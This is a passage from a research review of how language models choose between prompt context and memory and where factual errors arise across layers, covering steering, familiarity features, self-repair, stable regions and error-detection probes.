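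On unseen NQ-Swap questions, pushing Llama towards memory raised the share of memory-based answers from 33.7% to 56.8%. Pushing it towards the prompt raised the share of answers based on the passage from 49.4% to 55.5%. The effect was largest in Gemma 2 9B, where the share of memory-based answers rose from 32.8% to 80.9%.

The researchers then applied Llama's NQ-Swap direction to four other datasets without re-estimating it. The results varied widely:

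| Dataset | Kind of conflict | Answers from memory, before → after push to memory | Answers from prompt, before → after push to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | Fluent passage built around a false fact | 15.8% → 83.9% | 81.4% → 90.8% |
| MacNoise | Retrieved passage with an altered answer | 46.2% → 60.0% | 27.0% → 34.1% |
| MemoTrap | Instruction to end a familiar phrase differently | 66.7% → 75.4% | 30.0% → 53.3% |
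| CounterFact | Short false statement | 35.7% → 38.9% | 60.0% → 60.7% |

The steering direction carried over to every dataset but had almost no effect on CounterFact. Before steering, Llama followed the prompt in 81% of ParaConflict cases and 27% of MacNoise cases, so it does not consistently favour one source. Huang cites earlier work that found models highly receptive to coherent false accounts, more so than to text in which researchers had only swapped a name.

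It is also unclear how much the direction reflects conflict. Lou and colleagues estimated one other direction from passages that agreed with the model's memory and another from irrelevant passages. In this comparison, the conflict direction raised the share of ParaConflict questions answered from memory from 15.9% to 86.5%, while the other two raised it to 72.6% and 74.0%. The conflict direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with each of them. The researchers take the gap as evidence that part of the effect is specific to conflict, but most of the effect seems to come from the difference between having a passage and having none.

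Steering reduced accuracy when there was no conflict to resolve. On questions that Llama had answered with 100% accuracy, pushing it towards memory cut accuracy to between 80.8% and 98.0%, depending on the dataset, and pushing it towards the prompt cut accuracy to between 85.5% and 91.7%. Steering also failed to correct some false answers. After a passage that placed the George V Coast in Africa, the model kept answering "Africa" at every steering strength shown, instead of the correct answer, Antarctica.

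Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, report much weaker transfer between tasks. Using prompts in which the source and the model's memory agreed, they estimated directions in the hidden states for how authoritative a source appears. They then swapped the values along these directions between matched prompts with high and low authority. This reproduced 30% to 68% of authority's effect on the model's choice between the source and its memory. But a direction estimated on a different task closed only 9% of the gap, compared with 57% for one estimated on the same task.

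The two results are compatible. Lou and colleagues add a vector and tune its strength, so they can push a state further than it would normally go, and a strong push may change the answer even along a direction that the model hardly uses on its own. Shih and colleagues use only values that occur naturally, so their experiment is the better test of what an unedited model does.

The best layer for such an edit is also uncertain. *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (2024), the follow-up to the probing study, steers Llama 3 8B with features that a second network extracts from the model's internal states. According to *REAL* (2025), this method edits layers 13 to 16, but layers 5, 11 and 12 are also useful.

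### Planted falsehoods with and without attention

Attention makes it easy for a model to copy from the prompt, whether or not the prompt is right. In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) tested how much this matters by comparing Pythia models, which use attention, with Mamba models, which are state-space models. A state-space model carries a compressed summary forward and updates it at each token, rather than looking back at earlier positions. Both families learned from the same text with the same tokenizer, so the researchers could pair models of similar size.

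They planted a false version of each of 111 facts, such as Sydney as the capital of Australia, among true but unrelated statements. It came first, in the middle or last in a text of 9 or 31 lines, which made 666 tests per model. The right-hand columns of the table cover only the 31-line tests on facts that both models had answered correctly without a text:

| Pythia / Mamba size | Pythia repeated the falsehood (of 666) | Mamba repeated it (of 666) | Pythia, facts both knew | Mamba, facts both knew |
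|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M / 370M | 646 | 427 | 80 of 87 | 28 of 87 |
| 1B / 790M | 653 | 542 | 73 of 78 | 40 of 78 |
| 1.4B / 1.4B | 648 | 186 | 235 of 243 | 63 of 243 |
| 2.8B / 2.8B | 650 | 566 | 264 of 279 | 210 of 279 |

At 2.8 billion parameters, the attention model repeated 98% of the falsehoods and the state-space model repeated 85%. The gap was much larger at 1.4 billion, so it does not change steadily with size. Sadi and colleagues also tested a smaller pair of models but did not interpret the results, because both often failed to read the planted line.

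Mamba may simply be worse at reading the text. When the longer texts supplied a true fact that Mamba-2.8B had not learned, the model gave it in 7 of 8 cases, but that is a very small sample, and the researchers accept that Mamba may read a line less reliably when it competes with something in memory. Other research has found state-space models weaker at recalling information from the prompt. Mamba-2.8B also repeated a smaller share of falsehoods as the text grew longer, falling from 94% with 9 lines to 76% with 31, which fits either explanation.

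The families differ in more than attention, so attention may not explain the whole gap. All the models were base models with at most about 3 billion parameters. The texts were synthetic and in English, and a program scored the answers by matching words. Removing attention didn't improve recall, since both 2.8B models answered only 3 of 200 difficult questions correctly without a text.

The prompts also began with two worked examples that instructed the models to answer only from the text. Under that instruction, "Sydney" was the faithful answer, and Mamba was the less faithful model. In this experiment, greater faithfulness to the prompt meant more factual errors.

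### When following the prompt improves accuracy

Holding a hidden state closer to the prompt should make answers more faithful, but it makes an answer more accurate only if the prompt is right. Over many questions, the prompt has to be right more often than memory. Let f be the share of questions on which a model follows the passage, c the share on which the passage is right, and m the share on which memory is right. If the model's choice of source is unrelated to which one is right, then:

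accuracy = f × c + (1 − f) × m

Suppose a model's memory is right 60% of the time and the passage in its prompt is right 90% of the time. Raising f, the share of answers the model takes from the passage rather than from memory, from 70% to 90% improves accuracy from 81% to 87%. If the passage is right only 40% of the time, the same change lowers accuracy from 46% to 42%.

Benchmark scores can hide this loss. When Lou and colleagues pushed Llama to rely more on the prompt, its score on RGB, a set of 100 questions with deliberately false passages, rose from 62% to 82%. Like NQ-Swap, RGB counts the false passage's answer as correct, so the higher score means that Llama gave about 20 more false answers.

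A better method would make the model follow the passage only when it is the more reliable source, but neither a probe nor a steering direction can establish whether it is. Huang gives the example of a passage that names the previous holder of an office. The model should copy that name if the user asks who held the office according to the document, but not if the user asks who holds it today.

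## At which layers do factual errors begin?

Factual errors probably have no single starting layer, because a model can give a wrong answer for at least three reasons. If it names Sydney as the capital of Australia, it may never have learned that the capital is Canberra. It may have learned the fact but failed to retrieve it for this prompt. Or "Canberra" may have been the leading answer in the middle layers until later layers put "Sydney" ahead.

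Stabilising the hidden states would help most with such a late reversal. An earlier state already favours "Canberra", so keeping later states close to it could preserve the right answer. When retrieval fails, the hidden state lacks information that a layer should have added. Limiting what layers add won't supply that information, though it might keep out a wrong answer. If the model never learned the fact, the best it can do is decline to answer. The case for stabilising therefore depends heavily on how many errors are late reversals.

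### Finding out what a model knows

One wrong answer doesn't show whether a fact is missing or the model failed to retrieve it. *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) separates the two by sampling five answers to each question. The model is classed as knowing the answer if four or five are right, as not knowing it if none is right, and as having no clear preference otherwise. The test is easy to run but crude. A model that gives the right answer 20% of the time has a 33% chance of missing it in all five samples and being classed as not knowing it.

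They then looked for errors on questions that Llama 2 7B could answer. Before each trivia question, they placed three worked examples, either correct or slightly wrong, such as "Helium" for the element with the symbol H. They counted an error despite knowledge when the model answered correctly after the correct examples but the right answer fell in rank after the wrong ones. However, the prompts with wrong examples also replaced the label "answer" with "wrong answer", so a model that answered wrongly was arguably doing what the prompt suggested. The experiment shows that a prompt can stop a model from giving an answer it could otherwise give, but not how often models fail to give such answers without a prompt like this.

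In a second paper, *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024), the same researchers report that errors despite knowledge are common across models and datasets. They also found that different models fail on different examples, so a collection of one model's errors may be a poor guide to another's.

### When the fact is missing

A model that lacks a fact doesn't have to make an error, since it could say that it doesn't know. Whether it does so seems to depend partly on a signal in the middle layers that marks a name as familiar or unfamiliar. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found this signal with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates a hidden state h as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary:

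h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction, usually called a feature, and its weight a measures how active the feature is. Training keeps most of the weights at zero, which makes it easier to match a feature to a recognisable property.

The researchers asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. At the last token of each name, they then measured how well a feature told the two groups apart:

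separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

For features that mark unknown names, the subtraction was reversed. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the scores of the best features rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. One feature was active on the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" and another on the invented "Turquoise Submarine". Both worked across all four types of name.

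To test what these features do, the researchers added the features' directions to the hidden states of the chat version of the model. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline almost all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names. Removing that direction from the weights made it decline far less often. When asked about a made-up basketball player, Wilson Brown, the unedited model declined to answer, but with the "known" feature strengthened, it made up an answer. Across the 100 questions, though, strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly. The added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden states, so the results may overstate what the features normally do. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

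Anthropic reported a similar mechanism in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, the model declines to answer by default, and features for familiar subjects switch that default off. An error can follow when a name activates these features but the model lacks the particular fact. For example, the model gave a made-up answer to a prompt about the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Several features for known names and known answers were active, though more weakly than on a question about Michael Jordan. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed them, the features for declining grew stronger, and with enough suppression the model declined to answer. Activating such features for an unfamiliar name weakened the features for declining, and the model made up an answer.

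In both models, the signal reflects whether the name is familiar, so it can be correct when the answer is wrong. In an example from the forum post *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic. Steering with the familiarity features still worked despite this error. If a familiar name has switched off the refusal, holding the hidden state steady would preserve the mistake. Preventing the mistake would require changing the hidden state, which would produce a refusal rather than the right answer.

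### When retrieval fails

*Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes in the most detail where recall fails. It builds on the account by Geva and colleagues, in which early MLPs add information to the subject's hidden state and later attention heads extract the answer. If either process fails, the answer is likely to be wrong.

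The researchers ran about 80,000 fill-in-the-blank prompts from ParaRel, a dataset of simple facts, through three models and collected more than 23,000 errors per model. For each error, they applied the logit lens to the MLP output at the subject's last token in every layer and recorded the highest rank the true answer reached. If the answer never entered the top 1% of the vocabulary, they classed the error as an enrichment failure, meaning the MLPs had not supplied the answer. Otherwise they classed it as an extraction failure, meaning the attention heads had not selected it.

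| Model | Accuracy | Share of errors from enrichment | Share of errors from extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 49.7% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 24.8% | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J | 26.6% | 67.3% | 32.7% |

These shares depend heavily on the cut-off. The top 1% is 320 tokens for Llama 2 and 502 for the other two models, and the true answer needs to reach it in only one layer. If the answer's rank were random and independent in each of 32 layers, it would reach the top 1% at least once 28% of the time. Ranks in neighbouring layers are related, so the real figure is probably lower, but some of the extraction failures may still be questions whose answer the model never had. The cut-off can also miss answers the model did have, since the attention heads that Geva and colleagues studied often extracted answers from outside the top 1%.

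Enrichment failures, in which the true answer never appears at the subject's position, may also have either of two causes. The model may not have learned the fact, or it may have learned it but failed to retrieve it. Yu and colleagues suspect that GPT-J has learned less about the world. Sampling several answers to the same questions, as Simhi and colleagues did, would help to distinguish the two causes.

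To test the causes, Yu and colleagues added random noise to the subject's embeddings. Sometimes this made the model favour the true answer over the false one it had given before. They kept the noise that had this effect and swapped individual MLP and attention outputs between the original run and the noisy one, measuring the change in:

log (probability of the false answer / probability of the true answer)

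The outputs that mattered most in enrichment failures came from lower-layer MLPs at the subject's tokens, while those that mattered most in extraction failures came from upper-layer attention at the last token before the answer.

The result supports the division into early and late failures, but is weaker evidence about how to repair them. The paper describes the swap once as putting outputs from the original run into the noisy one, and once as the reverse. Either would show that these outputs affect the balance between the two answers, but only putting outputs from the noisy run into the original one would be a repair. The measure also compares only two answers, so it can improve while the model moves to a third answer that is also wrong.

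The noise made the model favour the true answer in 55% of attempts on extraction failures, but in only 14% of attempts on enrichment failures. Yu and colleagues suggest that in extraction failures the model has already retrieved the right answer and is close to choosing it. If so, many of these failures are near-ties, which a disturbance can resolve either way. Stabilising the hidden states would tend to preserve the answer that was already ahead, which in these cases is the wrong one.

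The researchers then tried to repair both processes by fine-tuning. Their training objective raised the true answer's probability in the MLP outputs, and raised it relative to the false answer in the attention outputs. They trained each model on questions it had got wrong and tested it on rewordings of the same questions. They also checked whether it still answered other questions correctly that it had got right before:

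| Model | Reworded Natural Questions, ordinary → targeted training | Earlier right answers kept, ordinary → targeted | Reworded TruthfulQA, ordinary → targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.8% → 47.6% | 82.3% → 95.5% | 44.1% → 48.2% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 37.9% → 46.9% | 89.9% → 92.4% | 34.7% → 45.9% |
| GPT-J | 34.4% → 43.8% | 86.0% → 89.4% | 46.0% → 49.7% |

The middle column is for Natural Questions. On TruthfulQA, targeted training kept slightly fewer of the earlier right answers than ordinary training in two of the three models. Targeted training was consistently better at correcting errors, by about 4 to 11 percentage points. But the training supplied the true answers, so it could also have taught the models facts they had never learned. The gains don't show that a model can recover a fact it already has without being given the answer.

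An extraction failure may also start well before the attention heads where it appears. Ferrando and colleagues found that heads in layers 18 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B, which extract facts about a name, attended less to unfamiliar names than to familiar ones. Strengthening the "unknown" feature at the name's last token reduced this attention even for familiar names. If that feature were active by mistake, an error in the middle layers would cause the failure seen in the upper ones.

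### When later layers overturn the right answer

The best evidence of late reversals comes from prompts designed to mislead. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models up to 40 worked examples with consistently wrong labels. In a toy version, the examples might label tomato, garlic and kale as "sport" before the model has to label "beet". The main experiments used 14 text classification datasets, for tasks such as sorting news by topic or reviews by sentiment. The researchers applied the logit lens at each layer of 11 models to see which label the model favoured at that point.

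In the early layers, accuracy was similar after correct and wrong examples. It then diverged at what the paper calls a critical layer, rising after correct examples and falling after wrong ones. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. In Llama 2 7B, it happened somewhere in layers 13 to 17. Switching off everything above a chosen layer had these average effects:

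| Model | Last layer kept | Accuracy after wrong examples, full model → cut short | Accuracy after correct examples, full model → cut short |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 16 | 37.4% → 47.7% | 65.5% → 64.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 30 | 42.0% → 44.6% | 54.2% → 53.7% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32 | 45.2% → 46.1% | 61.7% → 62.2% |

GPT-J's substantial gain means that at least 10% of its answers were right after layer 16 but wrong by the end. The true share could be higher, because later layers may also have corrected some answers. The other two gains are small compared with standard errors of about 1.5 points. Llama 2 7B showed the effect more consistently, with predictions at layer 19 that were more accurate than its final ones on all 14 datasets.

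Late attention heads seem to cause most of the reversal in GPT-J. Switching off only the attention heads above layer 16 raised accuracy after wrong examples to 47.6%, while switching off only the MLPs left it at 38.0%. Halawi and colleagues identified five heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class, such as the "sport" after "tomato" when the question is about "beet". Removing these five, about 1% of the model's heads, narrowed the accuracy gap between correct and wrong examples by an average of 38.9% and had little effect on accuracy after correct examples. The researchers chose the heads using only the toy task, so the result is less likely to be a fluke of the test data.

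A method that held GPT-J's later states close to the state at layer 16 might therefore help when the examples in a prompt are wrong. It is debatable whether that counts as correcting a factual error, because forty examples that call vegetables "sport" could reasonably define a new labelling rule, under which "sport" is the right label for beet. To check whether the models were only learning a new rule, the researchers replaced the sentiment labels with "A" and "B". Early layers did better than chance with the real labels but not with the replacements. This suggests that in the main experiment the middle layers' predictions did favour the true labels before later layers overrode them. Still, choosing among a few labels is very different from recalling a fact such as the name of a capital city.

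There is little evidence that later layers spoil right answers on ordinary prompts. Halawi and colleagues remark that models tend to "overthink" even after correct examples, and that stopping at the critical layer improved accuracy on most datasets. Yet their averages for correct examples barely change when they remove the later layers. Even an unchanged average could hide reversals, because if later layers spoiled six right answers per hundred questions and corrected six wrong ones, removing them would not change accuracy. Measuring how often right answers are lost would require counting changes in both directions on each question, using factual questions without misleading examples. The extraction failures that Yu and colleagues counted do not measure this, because an answer can be in the top 1% at the subject's position without ever ranking first at the end of the prompt.

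### Why studies point to different layers

*SYMLoc* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2025) argues that errors begin much earlier, in layers 2 to 4. The researchers ran five Gemma 2 and Llama models on questions from TruthfulQA and HaluEval, another benchmark for factual errors. They marked words that models often handle badly, such as negations, numbers and names, and measured how much attention these words received in each layer. This attention varied most from prompt to prompt in layers 2 to 4. In Gemma 2 2B, its standard deviation reached about 0.17 at layer 2, compared with 0.05 to 0.08 in deeper layers. The researchers interpret this variation as instability that later layers carry forward into a wrong answer.

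The data don't support the conclusion that factual errors begin in these layers. The layer measurements are not split into right and wrong answers, so the same spread might appear when a model answers correctly. On TruthfulQA, the study scored Gemma 2 2B as wrong on at least 99% of questions for every type of word, which leaves almost no right answers to compare. The researchers also didn't change anything in these layers to see whether the answers improved.

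The spread may also have causes unrelated to errors, such as differences in prompt length. Each position's attention weights add up to 1, so by this measure the average attention that a token receives in a prompt of T tokens is 1/T, which is 0.1 for ten tokens and 0.05 for twenty. Two prompts of different lengths will therefore tend to give different values even if the model handles both perfectly. Prompt length doesn't explain why the early layers varied most, but it shows that values can vary between prompts without instability within a prompt.

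Chen and colleagues found a clear difference between right and wrong answers late in the network, at layer 26 of 32 in the chat version of Llama 2 7B. They applied the logit lens to the subject's last token and checked whether the model's eventual answer was among the top 50 words. It was for 81% of right answers but only 24% of wrong ones. They chose layer 26 because information was easier to read in deep layers, and layers 26 to 30 gave similar results. The difference may have arisen much earlier.

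| Study | Model | What the researchers measured | Where it stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamba and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, 26 layers | Spread in attention to certain types of word | Layers 2–4 |
| Ferrando and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, 26 layers | Features that separate known from unknown names | Around layer 9 |
| Halawi and colleagues | GPT-J, 28 layers | Accuracy gap between correct and wrong examples | Layers 13–14 |
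| Chen and colleagues | Llama 2 7B chat, 32 layers | Whether the model's answer is readable at the subject | Layer 26 |

These studies point to different layers, but their findings need not conflict, because each study measured something different. Methods that skip layers add another claim, that errors start in the deep layers. Even for a single property, the result depends on the tools used. The forum post on Gemma 2 2B used transcoders, which approximate what an MLP computes, and found familiarity features spread over layers 4 to 10. In a separate experiment, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in an older Gemma model that distinguished right from wrong answers before the model gave them, with a score of 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The feature was in layer 13 of 18, but they used an existing autoencoder for that layer, so the result gives little evidence of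 where such a signal first appears.

The layer can also depend on what "begin" means. For example, on a good run, layer 9 might add 3 points to the score for "Canberra" and layer 20 might add 2 points to the score for "Sydney", so "Canberra" wins by 3 to 2. On a bad run, layer 9 adds only 1 point, so "Sydney" wins by 2 to 1. Comparing the two runs would place the error at layer 9, where they first differ. The logit lens would place it at layer 20, where "Sydney" first takes the lead. Adding 2 points to "Canberra" at layer 25 would correct the answer, although nothing went wrong there. Holding the hidden state steady after layer 9 would also correct it, but only because layer 20 adds to the wrong answer in this example.

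## Do later layers correct a disturbed hidden state?

Later layers often undo part of a disturbance, but they restore the output the model would have given anyway, whether or not it is true. An anchor is also a disturbance, so if the layers above it cancel small edits, a weak anchor may change nothing, while one strong enough to persist may damage the text. The correction also happens only within each token's computation, so once a wrong word is in the text, the model processes it like any other input.

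### Small changes and sharp boundaries

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, tested how far a hidden state can move before the output changes. They took two prompts and saved the hidden state at the last token of each, after the first layer. Calling these states A and B, they ran the first prompt again with A replaced by a blend of the two:

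blend = A + α(B − A)

When α is 0, the model runs normally, and when α is 1, the last position holds the other prompt's state. The researchers tried 50 evenly spaced values of α and measured how far the state after the final layer moved from its normal value.

One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very", which Qwen2-0.5B continues with "quiet", and "The house at the end of the street was in", which it continues with "a". The output barely changed at low values of α, jumped around the middle, and then levelled off again. The flat stretches correspond to what Janiak and colleagues call stable regions, which are sets of hidden states that all lead to nearly the same output.

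They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books, using Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was sharper in larger models and sharpened during training. Models with random weights gave almost straight lines, so models learn the regions. Most other model families the researchers looked at behaved similarly, but Gemma did not.

An anchor that moves a state within its region should therefore have almost no effect, while a slightly stronger one might cross a boundary and change the answer abruptly. This probably holds less well for edits in deeper layers, because fewer layers remain to absorb them. When the researchers edited Qwen2-1.5B after its seventh layer, the curve was smoother but still had a clear jump. They changed only the last position, so attention heads could still copy intact information from the rest of the prompt.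 An anchor applied at every position would remove that source of recovery.

A stable region can produce a false answer, because its definition doesn't refer to truth. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia, its hidden state may lie well inside a region where every state leads to "Sydney", in which case small edits would not correct the error. Yu and colleagues found that random noise reversed extraction failures far more often than enrichment failures, which suggests that some wrong answers are closer to a boundary than others.

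### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, disturbed models more drastically by deleting single layers or swapping two neighbouring layers. They then checked whether the model's top prediction for the next token stayed the same. They first tested GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models, and added Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 in a 2025 revision. The largest model had 6.9 billion parameters.

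The models kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions when a layer was deleted or two layers were swapped. That range almost certainly excludes the first layer, because deleting or moving it ruined every model's predictions. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models, though not in GPT-2. The middle layers were the most robust, and swapping two of them did less harm than deleting one. The effect of reordering depends heavily on which layers move, which may help explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether it damages a model.

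An earlier test in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* gave a more extreme result. Only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other barely worsened the model's predictions.

These experiments don't prove that later layers correct anything. A model could also perform well without a layer because that layer added little, or because other layers already did the same work. Lad and colleagues mention both redundancy and repair as possible reasons. Their main score measures agreement with the undisturbed model, so a false answer counts as a success if it stays the same after the deletion.

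### How later components compensate

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind tested whether later layers respond to a disturbance, using a 7-billion-parameter model and 1,209 factual prompts from CounterFact. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt, then measured how much each later layer's contribution to the score of the model's original top answer changed.

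A component's direct effect is the amount its output adds to a word's score. If later layers did not respond, removing that output would lower the score by the same amount. When the researchers removed a component's output in the middle layers, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the loss. Some of this came from attention. In one example, attention at layer 20 contributed more than usual after the researchers replaced the attention output at layer 18. The rest came from late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's score but lowered it less after the removal. By layer 23 of 32, almost all the compensation came from these MLPs.

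On average, the repair was incomplete at every layer after the thirteenth. It also occurred without dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout caused such backup behaviour.

McGrath and colleagues used prompts that the model could complete correctly, so the later layers were restoring right answers. But they tracked whichever word the model ranked first, and the mechanism they describe doesn't depend on that word being correct. If it works the same way for errors, an edit that lowers the score of "Sydney" by 1 point in the middle layers would lower its final score by only about 0.3 points. That would change the answer to "Canberra" only if "Sydney" had led by less than about 0.3 points.

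Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in single attention heads and on general text, using up to a million tokens per model. They tested GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models and defined self-repair as:

self-repair = change in the right word's score − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the right word's score. If replacing its output lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

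Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and very uneven. The model could restore most of a head's effect on one word and almost none on the next. Sometimes it overcompensated and predicted the right word more strongly without the head than with it.

Rushing and Nanda also expect compensation when a head that lowers the right word's score is removed. Removing the head should raise that score, but later components may partly lower it again. An anchor that suppresses the source of an error could therefore lose some of its benefit.

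Part of the compensation comes from erasure, in which a later component cancels some of what an earlier one wrote. If a head adds 1 point to a word's score and a later MLP subtracts 0.7 in response, the net contribution is 0.3. When the head is removed, the MLP no longer subtracts the 0.7, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1. A few neurons account for much of this erasure, but they differ from prompt to prompt, which makes it hard to switch the compensation off in advance.

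### What normalisation restores

Some self-repair involves no response from attention heads or MLPs at all. Before the model converts its final hidden state into scores, it divides the state by a factor proportional to its length. Removing a head's output usually makes the state shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and every score grows in size. Rushing and Nanda derive the effect for a head in the last layer. With S for the factor before the removal and S′ for the factor after it:

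change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose "Paris" has a score of 15 and "Lyon" 14.8, and a head that adds 0.5 to "Paris" is lost. If S/S′ is 1.02, the scores become:

| Stage | Paris | Lyon |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.00 | 14.80 |
| Head removed, old factor | 14.50 | 14.80 |
| Head removed, new factor | 14.79 | 15.10 |

The score for "Paris" falls by only 0.21, so by the definition above the self-repair is 0.29, more than half the loss. But "Lyon" now scores higher, and normalisation can't change that because it multiplies all the scores by the same factor. Under greedy decoding, this part of the repair therefore can't restore an answer that has lost its lead.

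Rushing and Nanda give about 30% as a rough estimate of normalisation's contribution, but they describe this once as a share of the head's direct effect and elsewhere as a share of the self-repair. They also warn that some self-repair may be a side effect of putting a model into internal states that no real text would produce. The same warning applies to anchoring, which may also put the model into states it never encountered in training.

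### Layers that reverse each other on ordinary text

Layers also counteract each other in unedited models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream, averaging over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, neighbouring layers tended to add partly opposing vectors, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two vectors are equally long, the second layer reverses 20% of what the first added. Layers further apart showed no such opposition on average.

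The pattern was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. It was absent early in training and emerged later, so the architecture alone doesn't explain it. GPT-2 and Phi models lacked the pattern, but Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in GPT-2, so the pattern and self-repair are probably at least partly separate effects.

Patrawala and colleagues also changed the strength of one layer's contribution and found that the next layer's reversal changed roughly in proportion. The next layer cancelled the contribution completely in some directions and reinforced it in a smaller set. They interpret this as one layer adding candidate features and the next removing the unsuitable ones. They suggest this may be one reason steering needs such large edits to have an effect.

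An anchor's effect depends on the direction it edits. Suppose a layer adds 1 unit in some direction and the next layer reverses 20% of it, leaving 0.8. If an anchor halves the addition to 0.5, the next layer reverses 0.1 and leaves 0.4, so the net contribution is still halved. In a direction where the next layer cancels the whole addition, the result is zero with or without the anchor.

Patrawala and colleagues call this reversal "correction", but they compared layers with each other, not with the facts. In Llama 3.1 8B, the reversal occurred more often on numbers, dates and punctuation than on words such as "sustainability", and more often as the preceding text grew longer. The researchers think it helps the model process tokens whose meaning depends on context. If so, an anchor that reduces these reversals could interfere with ordinary processing, especially of the numbers and dates that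 many factual answers contain.

### When the error is already in the text

These experiments all concern recovery across layers within a single prediction. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, considers errors that build up over many tokens. In this account, a model occasionally samples an unlikely word that fits the sentence but leads it away from the facts, and every later prediction then depends partly on that word. Krishnamurthy argues that transformers have no "strong restoring force" to counter this, so the text can remain fluent while drifting further from the truth.

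The argument depends on how a small deviation changes from step to step. If each step multiplied the deviation by 0.9, about 12% of it would remain after 20 steps, whereas a factor of 1.1 would make it almost seven times as large. Krishnamurthy claims that transformers are close to the neutral case, where the factor is 1 and the deviation stays the same size.

The review gives no measurements or citations for this claim, and the evidence from within single tokens doesn't fit it well. Janiak and colleagues found that small changes had little effect inside stable regions and large effects at the boundaries. Patrawala and colleagues found directions in which one layer completely cancels another's contribution. An average factor near 1 could hide both kinds of behaviour. The account also covers only errors that begin when the model samples an unlikely word, so it doesn't explain an error where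 "Sydney" is already the model's most probable answer.

The conclusion about text is more plausible than the argument for it. Once the model has written "The capital of Australia is Sydney", it predicts the next token at a new position, from text that includes the false statement. The hidden states at that position may be normal for such a text, in which case later layers have no disturbance to repair. The model can still write a correction, but it would have to contradict its own text. It may instead repeat the mistake, as the Pythia models did with falsehoods planted in their prompts.

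Errors can still accumulate across tokens even when the model recovers well within each one. Lad and colleagues report that a disturbed model keeps its original top prediction up to 95% of the time. At that rate, if each token's chance is independent, the model would reproduce a 20-token passage exactly only about 36% of the time. Many of the changes would be harmless, but any of them could introduce a factual error.

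A disturbance can also persist without changing the word the model writes. Attention at each layer uses the states of earlier positions at that same depth, so if a state is disturbed at layer 10 and repaired by layer 20, later tokens can still pick up the disturbed version at the layers in between.

An anchor would therefore have to act before the model writes the wrong word. After that, a reference state computed from the text so far would include the error, and keeping later states close to that reference state could make the model more likely to repeat "Sydney".

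## Do hidden states change more between layers when an answer is wrong?

Hidden states don't reliably change more between layers when an answer is wrong, though they differ between right and wrong answers. Classifiers that follow the states from layer to layer often detect errors better than classifiers that read a single layer, by learning complicated patterns from labelled examples. The simplest measures of how much a state moves predict errors poorly, and in some tests the states were less steady for right answers.

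### What a single layer shows

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) introduced a probe that predicts whether a statement is true from one layer's hidden state at a chosen token. In *ICR Probe*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared this probe with their own detector on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They measured AUROC, which here is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect. The single-layer probe scored between 69% and 82%, depending on the model and the questions.

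*Representations in Motion* (Yang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) found that, after the earliest layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the hidden states for true and false statements formed two clusters that a linear classifier could separate. Telling whether a model's own answers are true is harder. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (Badu, 2026) tested probes on Llama 3 8B's answers to TruthfulQA. A probe at layer 16 of 32 scored 63.8%, the best probe, at layer 24, scored 66.8%, and one at the last layer scored 66.1%.

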